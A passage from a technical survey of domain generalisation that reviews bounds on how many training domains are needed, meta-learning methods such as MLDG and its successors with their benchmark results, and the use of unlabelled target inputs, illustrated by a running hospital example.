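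The situation is similar when domains disagree about the outcome itself. *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024) studies a case in which each domain has its own correct label for each input, and the learner wants the label that most domains would give. Even unlimited records from one hospital reveal only that hospital's label, so each hospital supplies one vote. Suppose 55% of hospitals would label a type of patient high-risk. A majority vote gets this wrong 43% of the time with four source hospitals (breaking ties at random), 16% with 100, and about 2% with 400. In the worst case, coming within $\epsilon$ of the best possible error rate takes a number of domains proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$.

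### What a rival to pooled training has to show

Gouk and colleagues also prove that no method learning from the same source records and choosing from the same model class can guarantee an excess error of a smaller order than that of pooled training. Their proof combines two extreme cases. In one, all domains are identical, so the task is ordinary learning from $Kn$ records. In the other, each domain consists of a single individual repeated $n$ times, as if a thousand records from a hospital were a thousand copies of one patient, so the learner effectively has only $K$ examples.

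This limit applies to meta-learning that trains in episodes and ends with one fixed model, because the proof depends only on the procedure's inputs and outputs. But it concerns the hardest problems, and real hospitals have more than one kind of patient, so a method can still beat pooled training on particular data. It cannot have a general advantage that comes only from knowing which record belongs to which domain. Anyone proposing an alternative to pooled training should state what else about the domains it uses, and show that it does better on held-out domains than a pooled model tuned with equal care. The theorem does not cover predictors that also receive the target's unlabelled inputs, such as the kernel method of Blanchard and colleagues, or predictors that receive a description of the domain.

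Some facts about the domains reduce the number of sources needed, but they help pooled training too. If no classifier in the class has error rates that differ by more than $\sigma$ between any two domains, Gouk and colleagues can replace the domain part of the bound with $\sigma$, and the guarantee holds even with one source. For example, if hospitals treat the same two groups of patients in different proportions, and heart surgery makes up between 0 and 10% of cases, then $\sigma$ is at most 10 percentage points. This requires each group to have the same outcomes at every hospital, which was not true of heart-surgery patients in the Dutch hospitals.

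Few domains can also suffice if every domain contains the same kinds of individuals. Suppose hospitals differ only in their distribution of inputs, and no kind of patient is more than twice as common in one hospital as in another. A classifier with a 3% error rate in one hospital then has an error rate of at most 6% in any other, so a large dataset from one hospital may be enough. In both settings, Gouk and colleagues again find little room for improvement over pooled training.

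An analyst can sometimes make $\sigma$ small by choosing the class of models. If domains differ only in how images are rotated, a network whose output never changes under rotation has the same error in all of them. But every model in the class must have this property. Using the source data to search a broader class for models that look invariant doesn't give the guarantee, since a model can be invariant across the sources and still change in the target. Gouk and colleagues suggest using auxiliary data to define the class instead, through transfer learning or meta-learning. Meta-learning could then have an advantage, but it would come from the additional data.

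Other theoretical work also favours pooled training. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, model the problem as a game in which an opponent repeatedly creates new test distributions by reweighting subgroups. Pooled training, in some cases with added noise, achieves the best possible worst-case result in this game. *Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2026) gives conditions under which pooled training comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible error, without estimating how far the target is from the sources.

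### Counting domains that can fail separately

A model can have a low average error over domains and still be useless at some hospitals. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, therefore aim for an error below some limit in nearly every domain. They keep the assumption of independent draws, but instead of assuming that only the inputs shift, they assume that at least one classifier in the class has an acceptable error in every domain.

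Suppose there are two classifiers to choose from. One has an error rate of 30% in every hospital. The other makes no errors in half of the hospitals and is wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Pooled training picks the second because its average error is 25%. That is the right choice for someone who cares about the average patient, but in half of the hospitals its yes/no predictions are wrong as often as right.

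Dwork, Hu and Shao instead choose the classifier whose highest error on any source is lowest, which here is the first one. This rule can also fail with few sources, because it picks the second classifier if all the source hospitals come from the half where that classifier is perfect. The chance of this is 25% with two sources and 6% with four.

The number of domains the rule needs depends on how varied the failures can be. The idea comes from the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in a class can label in every possible combination. For example, classifiers that call a patient high-risk when a score exceeds some cut-off can give a single patient either label. But for two patients with different scores, no cut-off makes only the lower-scoring one high-risk, so the VC dimension is 1.

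The domain shattering dimension counts domains instead of individuals, and considers whether a classifier succeeds or fails on each domain instead of how it labels each individual. It is the size of the largest set of domains for which every split into two groups has some classifier that succeeds on every domain in one group and fails on every domain in the other. A classifier fails on a domain if its error there is above a chosen limit, and succeeds if its error is below that limit by at least a chosen margin.

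The dimension of the running example can be worked out by hand. Each predictor is a guess $a$ at the baseline, and its error in hospital $d$ is $1+(a_d-a)^2$. The error is squared, but Dwork, Hu and Shao note that their analysis also applies to regression. Let an error above 10 count as failure and one below 5 as success. A guess then succeeds if it is less than 2 away from the hospital's baseline and fails if it is more than 3 away.

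For two hospitals with baselines of 10 and 12, a guess of 11 succeeds at both, 8.5 only at the first, 13.5 only at the second, and 20 at neither. All four combinations are possible, so the dimension is at least 2. It cannot be 3, because a guess that is close to the lowest and highest of three baselines is also close to the one in between.

If $G$ is the domain shattering dimension and $K$ the number of source domains, then with high probability the chosen predictor exceeds the limit in at most a share of order $G/K$ of new domains, ignoring logarithmic factors. A dimension of 10 and a tolerance of 5% failing domains would therefore require roughly 200 source domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao also prove that no method can do much better in general, though their proof requires adding a few domains to the family and making the limit slightly stricter.

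In the running example, the rule guesses the midpoint between the lowest and highest source baselines, so a new hospital has a larger error than every source hospital exactly when its baseline lies outside their range. The new hospital is equally likely to hold any rank among the $K+1$ hospitals, so the probability of this is $2/(K+1)$, which is 40% with four sources, 18% with ten and 5% with forty.

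The domain shattering dimension can be as low as 1 when all domains resemble each other, and it is at most on the order of the VC dimension times the logarithm of one over the margin. But it is generally hard to compute, so an analyst with data from four hospitals usually cannot tell whether four are enough.

Assuming that one classifier is acceptable across domains is also demanding. The assumption fails in the running example if the sources include baselines of 7 and 12, since no guess is within 2 of both. A larger class of models is more likely to contain an acceptable classifier, but it may also have a higher dimension and need more domains.

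### Sources and targets chosen by an opponent

Hospitals that share data may not be a random sample of any population. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu also drop the assumption of random sampling, and let an opponent choose both the sources and the target. No method can guarantee a low error in that setting, so their goal of "rural readiness" is to do as well as the evidence allows.

Suppose some classifier in the class has an error rate below $e_0$ at every source. The analyst sets a somewhat higher limit, $e_1$, and rejects every classifier whose error exceeds it at any source. The source data provide no basis for preferring any one of the remaining classifiers for an arbitrary target. The theory guarantees that the learned model's error on the target is at most that of the worst remaining classifier, plus a small allowance.

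This guarantee can be uninformative. If no source hospital treats infants, the source data can't distinguish between classifiers that agree about adults but disagree about infants. A flexible class contains one of these that is wrong about every infant, so at a children's hospital the guarantee allows an error rate of 100%. More sources can help rule out classifiers, but only if the new sources differ from the existing ones in a way that matters for the target.

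The theorems do not say how many domains would be enough. They give the number of labelled records needed to find a survivor. For $K$ sources and a class with VC dimension $V$, the worst-case number is about

$$\frac{e_1}{(e_1-e_0)^2}\,K\,V,$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and a term for the level of confidence. To see why it grows with $K$, suppose that only one classifier is good at every source, and that each hospital reveals the faults of a different batch of the others. The learner then has to collect enough records at every hospital to reject that hospital's batch, and records from elsewhere do not help.

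The theory requires far fewer labelled records if a classifier can be kept despite failing at a small share $\gamma$ of the sources. A rejected classifier must then fail at more than that share, so a random selection of hospitals is enough to detect it. The factor $K$ in the number of records becomes $1/\gamma$. With $e_0=5\%$, $e_1=10\%$, $V=50$ and 100 source hospitals, the strict version needs about 200,000 labelled records and the relaxed version with $\gamma=10\%$ about 20,000, ignoring constants. With $\gamma=1\%$, there would be little or no reduction, since $1/\gamma$ is again 100. The relaxed guarantee is also weaker because more classifiers are kept, and they may include a worse one.

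The relaxation reduces the number of records needed, but not the number of hospitals. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu show that if the domains are in fact independent draws, every survivor does well in most new domains, but the number of source domains this takes still depends on the domain shattering dimension. The bound on the share of new domains in which a survivor may fail also includes $\gamma$, so an analyst who tolerates failure at 10% of the source hospitals should expect a guarantee that allows it at 10% or more of new ones.

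In the worst case, labels from the target reduce the source data required by at most a constant factor until the number of labels reaches the order of $V/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the allowance in the guarantee. With $V=50$ and $\Delta=0.1$, this is about 5,000 labels, which is roughly enough to learn from the target alone. If some classifier makes no errors in the target, the threshold is lower, about $V/\Delta$ or 500 labels.

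The theorem concerns the hardest problems, in which a small target sample leaves too many candidates to tell apart using the sources. Target labels can still be useful in ordinary problems. In the running example, hospitals differ in a single number, and even one target label gives some information about it.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu ignore how much computation their methods need. The methods search the whole class for a classifier with a low enough error on many subsets or batches of the source data, which is different from training one neural network. The results also apply only to yes/no outcomes.

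### Deep networks trained on a handful of domains

DomainBed, a widely used collection of image benchmarks for domain generalisation, contains seven datasets with three to six domains each, one of which serves as the target. With so few domains, the theorems guarantee almost nothing for deep networks. A large network can recognise whether an image is a photograph or a sketch, so for any chosen set of styles, the class contains a model that is right on those styles and wrong on the others. Such a class scores one half in the coin-toss measure, because half the tosses are heads on average. Gouk and colleagues' bound doubles this score, so it only limits the excess error to 100%.

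The lower bound of Wang, Wu and Zhang applies only when the number of domains is at least the VC dimension, which can be in the millions for a large network. The domain shattering dimension of such a network is unknown. In the setting of Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, the surviving networks may include some that fit every source style and fail on a new one. So none of these theorems shows whether four domains are enough for a particular dataset. The theorems also do not account for the starting weights, which have often been trained on millions of other images.

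Wang, Wu and Zhang directly tested the effect of more domains, using images of handwritten digits that they could recolour to create any number of domains. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Each domain has its own relation between colour and label, and in the target domain colour is uninformative.

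The table gives accuracy in the target domain for pooled training and three other methods. MLDG is a meta-learning method that trains in episodes, GroupDRO minimises the highest error among the source domains, and IRM is designed to find features whose relation to the outcome is the same in all domains.

| Source domains | Pooled training | MLDG | GroupDRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 67.4% | 67.1% | 55.0% |
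| 6 | 71.4% | 71.1% | 71.6% | 59.1% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 66.9% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 74.6% | 74.4% | 72.9% |

In Wang, Wu and Zhang's experiments, going from 4 to 192 domains raised the accuracy of pooled training by 7.4 points. MLDG beat pooled training at 16 of the 17 domain counts they tried, but never by more than 0.6 points. They left every method at its default settings, which may have hurt IRM in particular.

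The improvement probably occurs because colour becomes less useful for predicting the label as more source domains are merged. In each source domain, the rate at which colour matches the label is a random number between 0 and 1. With four domains, the average rate typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.14, so colour helps to predict the label in the merged data and a model learns to use it. With 192 domains, the average typically differs from 0.5 by 0.02, so a model gains little from using colour.

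The experiment is easier than many real problems. A predictor that ignores colour is right 75% of the time in every domain, so one predictor can do well in all of them. The target also falls in the middle of the range of sources, and a model that relies on colour would do much worse if colour were misleading in the target. Each additional domain added about 7,000 images, so the gain does not come only from the number of domains.

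## Training on simulated unseen domains

An analyst who knows nothing about the target domain can still train in episodes, treating some of the source domains as the target. *Learning to Generalize* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced MLDG (meta-learning for domain generalisation), the episodic method used in the experiment with recoloured digits.

MLDG adapts MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), a few-shot method that learns starting weights by taking trial gradient steps on training tasks. Li and colleagues kept the trial step during training but measured its effect on domains other than those used to compute it.

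### How one training step works

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights. Each training step of MLDG goes as follows.

1. Split the source domains at random into two groups, for example three hospitals and one.
2. Calculate the average loss $F(\theta)$ on the first group and its gradient $F'(\theta)$, the direction in which that loss rises fastest.
3. Take a trial step against the gradient, to $\theta-\alpha F'(\theta)$.
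4. Measure the loss $G$ on the second group with these trial weights.
5. Discard the trial weights, go back to $\theta$, and adjust it to reduce the first group's loss and the second group's loss after the trial step.

The next training step uses a new random split. Over the whole of training, the method minimises

$$F(\theta)+\beta\,G\big(\theta-\alpha F'(\theta)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the length of the trial step and $\beta$ the weight of the second group. The finished model goes to the target unchanged.

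If $\alpha=0$, there is no trial step, and the objective is the sum of the two groups' losses, which is pooled training apart from how much weight each domain gets. Any other difference between MLDG and pooled training must therefore come from the trial step. The trial step also makes training slower, because the step depends on $\theta$, so the exact update needs second derivatives of $F$. Many versions leave these out.

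### What the objective rewards

For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, a first-order Taylor expansion gives $G(\theta+\delta)\approx G(\theta)+G'(\theta)\cdot\delta$. The trial step is the change $\delta=-\alpha F'(\theta)$, so

$$G\big(\theta-\alpha F'(\theta)\big)\approx G(\theta)-\alpha\,F'(\theta)\cdot G'(\theta),$$

and the whole objective is approximately

$$F(\theta)+\beta G(\theta)-\alpha\beta\,F'(\theta)\cdot G'(\theta).$$

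The first two terms again amount to pooled training. The third contains the dot product of the two gradients, which is positive when the same change in the weights helps both groups and negative when a change that helps one group hurts the other. Because this term is subtracted, minimising the objective favours weights at which the same change helps both groups.

The hope is that a correction that helps three hospitals and also a fourth will help a fifth. A correction that helps the three but hurts the fourth probably reflects something specific to those three. This hope is plausible if the fifth hospital resembles the others, but the expansion contains no information about the fifth.

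### A one-parameter example

Take two source hospitals with baselines of 1 and 3, and let $\theta$ be a single guess at the baseline. Leaving out the noise, which does not depend on $\theta$, the losses are

$$F(\theta)=(\theta-1)^2,\qquad G(\theta)=(\theta-3)^2 .$$

Set $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=1$. At $\theta=0$ the gradient of $F$ is $-2$, so the trial step goes to 0.2. The second hospital's loss there is $(0.2-3)^2=7.84$, down from 9. The first-order expansion gives $9-0.1\times(-2)\times(-6)=7.80$. The difference of 0.04 is the second-order term, $\tfrac12\alpha^2F'^2G''$.

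At $\theta=0$, raising the guess lowers the loss at both hospitals, so the trial step helps. At $\theta=2$, the two hospitals' gradients have opposite signs. The trial step on the first hospital's loss moves the guess down to 1.8, which raises the second hospital's loss from 1 to 1.44.

With this split, the objective is lowest at $\theta=1.976$, and with the hospitals' roles swapped it is lowest at 2.024. MLDG draws splits at random, so it minimises the average of the two objectives, which is lowest at exactly 2, the pooled answer. The hospitals' gradients also conflict most at $\theta=2$, where their dot product, $4(\theta-1)(\theta-3)$, is most negative. MLDG still settles there because the total loss is lowest at that point.

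The same happens in the running example. The four hospitals with baselines of 7, 10, 11 and 12 have squared-error losses of the same shape, so MLDG returns the mean baseline, 10, whatever the sizes of the two groups. The expected error on a new hospital stays at 6.

### When the result can differ from pooled training

The two methods give the same answer here because both losses have the same curvature. Suppose the second hospital's loss is three times as steep, $3(\theta-3)^2$. Pooled training then gives 2.5, and MLDG, averaged over both splits, gives 2.70. A trial step on the steep loss moves any starting $\theta$ more than half of the way to 3. The first hospital's loss after that step depends much less on the starting $\theta$, so that hospital has less influence on the result.

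For the same two losses, MAML gives 1.86, on the other side of the pooled answer, because it tests each domain after a gradient step on that same domain. That step removes most of the error on the steep loss, so the flat one matters more. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, prove this for linear regression in general. MAML's solution lies closer to the tasks on which gradient descent is slow, and it has a large advantage only if those tasks have similar solutions that lie far from the solutions of the easy tasks. If all tasks have equal curvature, MAML has no advantage. Their setting includes labelled examples from the target, so the theorem does not cover MLDG. There is also no general reason to expect an unseen hospital to be closer to 2.70 than to 2.5.

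In a network with millions of weights, curvature will differ between domains in almost every direction, so the best weights under the two methods will usually differ. But large networks can often fit all of their training data. If a setting of the weights brings the loss on every source domain to zero, all the gradients are zero too, so the trial step leaves the weights unchanged and the MLDG objective is also zero. The objective is therefore the same for every setting that fits all the sources perfectly, although some of these settings may work much better than others on the target.

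MLDG can still differ from pooled training in the route the weights take. In the example with equal curvature, the gradient is $4(\theta-2)$ for pooled training and $3.28(\theta-2)$ for MLDG, so both head to the same minimum, but MLDG moves at 82% of the speed. If both losses were four times as steep, it would move at 52% of the speed. With several parameters, MLDG therefore slows learning more in steep directions than in flat ones, so a model whose training stops early will have learned different things than it would have under pooled training. In practice, people stop early, usually when the model does best on held-out records from the source domains.

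None of this conflicts with the limit that Gouk and colleagues proved, which concerns the hardest problems and not any particular dataset.

### The original experiments

Li and colleagues tested MLDG on PACS, which contains 9,991 photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth, holding out each style in turn. All models started from AlexNet, an image network already trained on a large general collection of photographs.

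Pooled training classified 67.2% of the images correctly and MLDG 70.0%. With the trial step switched off ($\alpha=0$), accuracy was 67.9%, so most of the gain came from the trial step. More than half of the overall gain came from the sketches, where accuracy rose from 53.1% to 59.0%. On photographs and paintings it rose by 1.3 points. Li and colleagues report a single figure for each style and no variation between runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the 2.8-point gain is due to chance.

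They also tried two variants based on the mathematics. One replaces the dot product in the expansion with the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so that only their directions count, and it reached 68.4%. The other penalises the size of the second group's gradient after the trial step, on the grounds that a good solution should need no further correction, and it reached 67.5%. The cosine version is the most direct test of the idea that agreement between gradients is what matters, and it recovered less than half of MLDG's gain.

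The other experiments used reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In cart-pole, it moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns one point per time step, up to 200. The domains differed in pole length, or in both pole length and cart mass. In mountain car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get over a mountain, and the domains differed in the mountain's height. In each experiment, the program trained in six domains and was tested in three others without further learning. "Undo-bias" in the table is an older method that separates what the domains share from what is specific to each.

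| Method | Cart-pole score, length varies | Cart-pole score, length and mass vary | Mountain car, failed games | Mountain car, steps in successful games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source domain, chosen at random | 134 | 98 | 55% | 191 |
| Pooled training | 97 | 144 | 5% | 141 |
| Undo-bias | 114 | 150 | 8% | 124 |
| MLDG | 165 | 171 | 5% | 126 |
| MLDG, cosine variant | 130 | 148 | 0% | 312 |
| MLDG, gradient-size variant | 175 | 165 | 100% | none |

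MLDG did well in all three experiments, and its lead over pooled training was much larger than on images. Pooled training was erratic in the first experiment, with a standard deviation of 73 across ten repetitions, and it did worse than training on one environment.

The MLDG variant that penalises gradient size had the best score in the first experiment but failed every game of mountain car. The cosine variant always reached the goal in mountain car but took more than twice as long as MLDG. Someone choosing between these variants without rewards from the target domain could easily have picked the wrong one. The held-out environments were also selected at random from the same small set as the sources, which helps any method that relies on the sources.

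### Learning a penalty, a loss or a feature geometry

Balaji, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2018), in *MetaReg*, objected that MAML's objective suits quick adaptation to a new task, which is impossible when the target supplies no data. They also found MLDG hard to scale to deeper networks. Their method leaves the weights to ordinary training and meta-learns a regulariser, a penalty that discourages certain weights:

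$$R_\phi(\theta)=\sum_i\phi_i\,|\theta_i| .$$

Each weight $\theta_i$ in the network's final layers has its own penalty coefficient $\phi_i$. A positive coefficient pushes the weight towards zero and a negative one makes it grow. To learn the coefficients, the method takes final layers it has fitted to one source domain, trains them for several more steps on that domain with the penalty, and measures their loss on a second source domain without the penalty. It then adjusts the coefficients to lower this loss. After repeating this for many pairs of domains, it fixes the coefficients and trains new final layers on all the source domains together.

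With paintings as the target, this penalty raised accuracy from 79.9% to 83.7%, while an ordinary penalty with equal coefficients gave 79.7%. So the coefficients matter, though Balaji and colleagues did not check whether coefficients learned from random halves of the pooled data would have done as well. Across all four styles, the gain over pooled training was 3.3 points with AlexNet but 1.8 and 1.0 with two deeper networks. For classifying product reviews as favourable or unfavourable, the gain was 0.5 points.

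*Feature-Critic Networks for Heterogeneous Domain Generalisation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) instead learns an additional loss, which a small network computes from the main model's features. At each step, the method calculates two updates on the training group, one with this extra loss and one without, then adjusts the small network so that the update with the extra loss does better on the held-out group. In the paper's digit experiment, the extra loss hurt performance at first, then helped, and finally made no difference, by which time the main model fitted the source data almost perfectly.

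*Feature-Critic Networks* also includes a test on ten large image datasets with different classes, but the final classifier in that test uses labelled target images, so the test is not zero-shot in the sense used here. On rotated digits, with no target data available, Feature-Critic did slightly better than pooled training, while MetaReg and another purpose-built method did worse than pooled training.

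Dou, Castro and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Generalization via Model-Agnostic Learning of Semantic Features*, keep the trial step but change what they measure after it. Their method, MASF, uses two hand-designed losses. One requires the domains to have similar patterns of confusion between classes. For example, if a model is more likely to mistake cartoon dogs for horses than for houses, the same should be true of photographs. The other draws images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, regardless of domain.

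Dou and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately on PACS. Accuracy was 71.7% with pooled training, 72.5% with episodic training on the ordinary loss (their version of MLDG), 73.9% with the two new losses but no episodes, and 75.2% with everything combined. Most of the gain therefore did not require simulating unseen domains.

The table collects the results on PACS from the four papers, all with AlexNet.

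| Method | What it learns or changes | Pooled training in the same paper | The method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLDG | Weights that also do well after a trial step | 67.2% | 70.0% |
| MetaReg | A penalty on the final layers | 69.3% | 72.6% |
| Feature-Critic | An extra loss computed from the features | 68.7% | 70.4% |
| Feature-Critic, more training images | The same | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| MASF | Features that group by class across domains | 71.7% | 75.2% |

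Results for pooled training vary by 4.5 points between the rows, more than any method gains over it. Some of this variation comes from how many images of each style were used in training, and some probably comes from tuning. Dou and colleagues' pooled model would have beaten MLDG's published 70.0%, so comparing a new method with an old figure for pooled training means very little. Standardised re-tests, which tune all methods alike, have mostly found small gains or none. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) found the same for methods that combine several kinds of input.

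Dou and colleagues also tried a medical task, separating types of brain tissue in scans from four clinical centres. Networks trained on one centre scored between 73.5% and 88.4% on centre D, measured by how well the predicted areas overlapped the true ones. Pooled training on the other three centres scored 88.6%, and MASF scored 89.5%. On the other centres, MASF beat pooled training by 0.2 to 1.3 points. A hospital choosing between a vendor with a better algorithm and one with data from more centres should probably choose the one with more data.

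### Questions to unseen databases

PACS has three source domains for each target, but semantic parsing, the translation of ordinary questions into a formal language, can have hundreds. *Meta-Learning for Domain Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Wang, Lapata and Titov, 2020) treats each database as a domain. The model translates questions such as "How many farms are there?" into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It is tested on new databases with different subjects and tables. The method, DG-MAML, is MLDG under a new name. Each training step samples some databases as the simulated sources and others as the simulated targets.

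Training on simulated unseen domains raised accuracy on Spider, a benchmark of English questions, from 55.6% with ordinary training to 58.0%, averaged over three runs. On a version with Chinese questions about the same English databases, accuracy rose from 29.7% to 34.3%. Both gains are larger than the uncertainty that Wang, Lapata and Titov report. Leaving out the second derivatives made training twice as fast but kept about half of the gain in English (56.8%) and a somewhat larger share in Chinese (32.5%).

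Much of the difficulty is working out which table column a question refers to. The base model had a hand-made aid that matched words in the question to column names. Without it, accuracy on the English questions dropped to 38.2%, and DG-MAML raised accuracy by 5.3 points instead of 2.4. Chinese questions share no words with English column names, which may explain why the gain was also larger on the Chinese questions. In a separate test, a classifier that used the model's internal representations found the relevant columns slightly better after DG-MAML, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 72.1% against 70.2%.

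The gain is still small compared with the drop in score from moving to new databases. The base model scored 78.2% on new questions about databases in the training data, although this was a different set of questions. DG-MAML also raised that score by 1.1 points, so part of its effect may come from reducing overfitting in general, which has little to do with new domains.

The model's input in this experiment includes the names of the target's tables and columns, which give some information about the target, so the limit of Gouk and colleagues does not apply. Training on hundreds of databases can also show how such a description bears on the answer, whereas three image styles are too few for that.

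### Recent successors and stronger baselines

Several later methods aim more directly for agreement between gradients. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021) introduce Fish in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*. Fish takes one step on each source domain in turn, then moves the original weights part of the way towards the final weights. This approximately maximises the dot product between the domains' gradients without second derivatives. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* that infinitely many update directions have this property. Their method, Arith, moves towards the average of the intermediate weights, which should lie closer to the middle of the domains' separate solutions.

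They ran the competing methods themselves on five image benchmarks. They also combined each method with weight averaging over the course of training, which does not use domains.

| Method | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 63.6% | 65.9% |
| MLDG | 64.1% | 66.4% |
| Fish | 64.3% | 66.5% |
| Arith | 65.0% | 66.7% |

Weight averaging improved pooled training more than any of the meta-learning methods did, and Arith's lead fell from 1.4 points to 0.8 when every method used weight averaging. Vuong and colleagues got 66.9% from weight averaging alone, which is higher than any result in this table.

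A further experiment on PACS tested whether using a single domain in each step matters. Pooled training reached 84.7% accuracy. Arith reached 85.9% when its steps used random mixtures of all the domains and 86.5% when each step used one domain. So about two thirds of Arith's gain over pooled training did not depend on knowing each image's style. For a MAML-style method, splitting by domain under the same optimiser settings lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 84.4%.

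The newest work comes from the detection of fake speech, where every new speech generator is an unseen domain. Qin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, found that the two groups' gradients pointed in conflicting directions in over 43% of training steps. They remove the part of the second gradient that opposes the first:

$$G'\;\leftarrow\;G'-\frac{F'\cdot G'}{\lVert F'\rVert^2}\,F'\qquad\text{if } F'\cdot G'<0 .$$

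In the one-parameter example, the gradients conflict everywhere between 1 and 3, and the rule removes all of $G'$. Each step then follows the gradient of whichever hospital is in the first group, and the guess again ends up at 2 on average. In a large network, the rule removes only part of $G'$. An earlier version of the method, *DGS-MLDG* (2026), beat plain MLDG, which was only marginally better than pooled training.

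In the same paper, Qin, Lee and colleagues compared two choices of simulated targets. With three types of fake speech in the first group and three similar ones in the second, the detector reached 67.1% accuracy on a separate dataset. When the second group contained three very different types, it reached 95.0%. This comparison does not show that a simulated shift should resemble a real one, although the idea is reasonable. The three different types came from the training part of the collection that also supplied the test recordings, so the second detector had learned from much more relevant data. A fair test would have trained a pooled model on the same six types.

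In *Source-Directed Trajectory Perturbation at First-Order Cost for Domain Generalization in Speech*, Qin, Lee and Tu (2026) made the comparison fairer by giving the pooled-training baseline the same recordings as the meta-learning methods, including the copies with added noise. They tested two network designs on four unseen datasets. Plain MLDG had a lower error than the baseline in three of the eight comparisons and a higher error in five. Their new variant had a lower error in all eight. For example, one design's error on recordings collected from the internet fell from 8.0% to 6.0%.

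The variant takes the usual trial step and then moves the weights a fixed distance $\rho$ back uphill on the first group's loss before measuring the second group's. This is the same as a trial step of length

$$\alpha_{\text{eff}}=\alpha-\frac{\rho}{\lVert F'\rVert}.$$

With the settings they used, $\alpha=0.001$ and $\rho=0.01$, this length is negative whenever the gradient is shorter than 10. The step then increases the first group's loss, and the last term of the expansion changes sign, so the objective no longer rewards agreement between the gradients. If the gradients were that short for most of training, the improvement must come from something else, possibly finding weights where small changes barely increase the loss. Pooled training with a similar protection against sensitive weights did better in one of the eight comparisons and tied in another.

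The result is also sensitive to $\rho$. At half the chosen value, the variant had a higher error than the pooled baseline in four of the six comparisons that Qin, Lee and Tu ran. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so it is unknown how many of the eight wins would recur in a second run.

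## Using unlabelled inputs from the target

MLDG and related methods use the same model for every target. But a hospital that has never recorded outcomes usually has its current patients' records, which show what kind of hospital it is. If hospitals with sicker patients also tend to have higher baselines, these records can help predict the new hospital's baseline. An analyst can estimate how strong this relationship is from the source hospitals, which have both inputs and outcomes, and then apply it to the new hospital, which has only inputs.

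### From the average input to the baseline

In the running example, let $z_d$ be the average severity score at hospital $d$. Suppose that across hospitals $z_d$ and the baseline $a_d$ are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9. This could happen if hospitals that receive severe cases also receive patients who are ill in ways the score misses. A straight line in $z_d$ then explains $0.9^2=81\%$ of the variance of the baselines and leaves $4\times(1-0.81)=0.76$ unexplained. Predicting with the exact line would give an expected squared error of 1.76, compared with at least 5 without any information about the target.

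In practice the analyst has to fit the line to $K$ points, one for each source hospital. For a target with average score $z_T$, the expected squared error in the predicted baseline is

$$0.76\left(1+\frac1K+\frac{(z_T-\bar z)^2}{S}\right),\qquad S=\sum_{d=1}^{K}(z_d-\bar z)^2 .$$

The 1 is the target's own departure from the line, and $1/K$ comes from error in the line's height. The last term comes from error in its slope and grows as the target moves away from the average source. To average it over targets, let $v$ be the variance of $z_d$ across hospitals. The numerator has mean $v(1+1/K)$. $S/v$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom, whose reciprocal has mean $1/(K-3)$, and it is independent of the numerator. The last term therefore averages $(1+1/K)/(K-3)$, and the total is

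$$0.76\left(1+\frac1K\right)\left(1+\frac1{K-3}\right)=0.76\left(1+\frac1K\right)\frac{K-2}{K-3}.$$

The factor multiplying 0.76 is 2.5 for four sources and 1.05 for 40. Adding the noise variance of 1 gives expected errors of 2.9 and 1.8. With three sources the average error is infinite, because three hospitals sometimes have almost identical average scores, which can put the fitted slope very far from the true slope.

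| Source domains | Error without target inputs | With them, correlation 0.9 | With them, correlation 0.5 | Correlation needed to gain anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2.9 | 8.5 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0.16 |

The last column follows from comparing the two errors. Both contain the factor $1+1/K$, so with a correlation of $\rho$ the line helps only if $(1-\rho^2)(K-2)/(K-3)<1$, that is, if $\rho^2>1/(K-2)$. With four sources the threshold is $\rho^2>1/2$, so at a correlation of 0.5 an analyst does better to ignore the target's inputs, even though they contain information.

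Four hospitals are also too few to show which case applies. If baselines and average scores are unrelated, the correlation in a sample of four is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so one time in ten it will be above 0.9 or below −0.9.

These figures assume enough target patients to estimate $z_T$ precisely. If the variance of scores within a hospital is nine times the variance of hospital averages, and there are plenty of source hospitals, the expected error is 4.7 given only the patient's own score, 3.3 given the scores of ten patients, and 2.0 given a hundred. The first figure is below 5 because one patient's score is weak evidence of the hospital's average, which pooled training can use by fitting a steeper slope.

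### Marginal transfer learning

Real domains differ in more than one average, so Blanchard and colleagues use the whole distribution of inputs, or marginal distribution, and call their approach marginal transfer learning. The predictor $f(P_X,x)$ takes both the individual's input $x$ and the distribution $P_X$ it came from. Training minimises the average loss over the source domains, as pooled training does, with a penalty on complicated predictors. Unlike in pooled training, each labelled record comes with all the inputs from its own domain.

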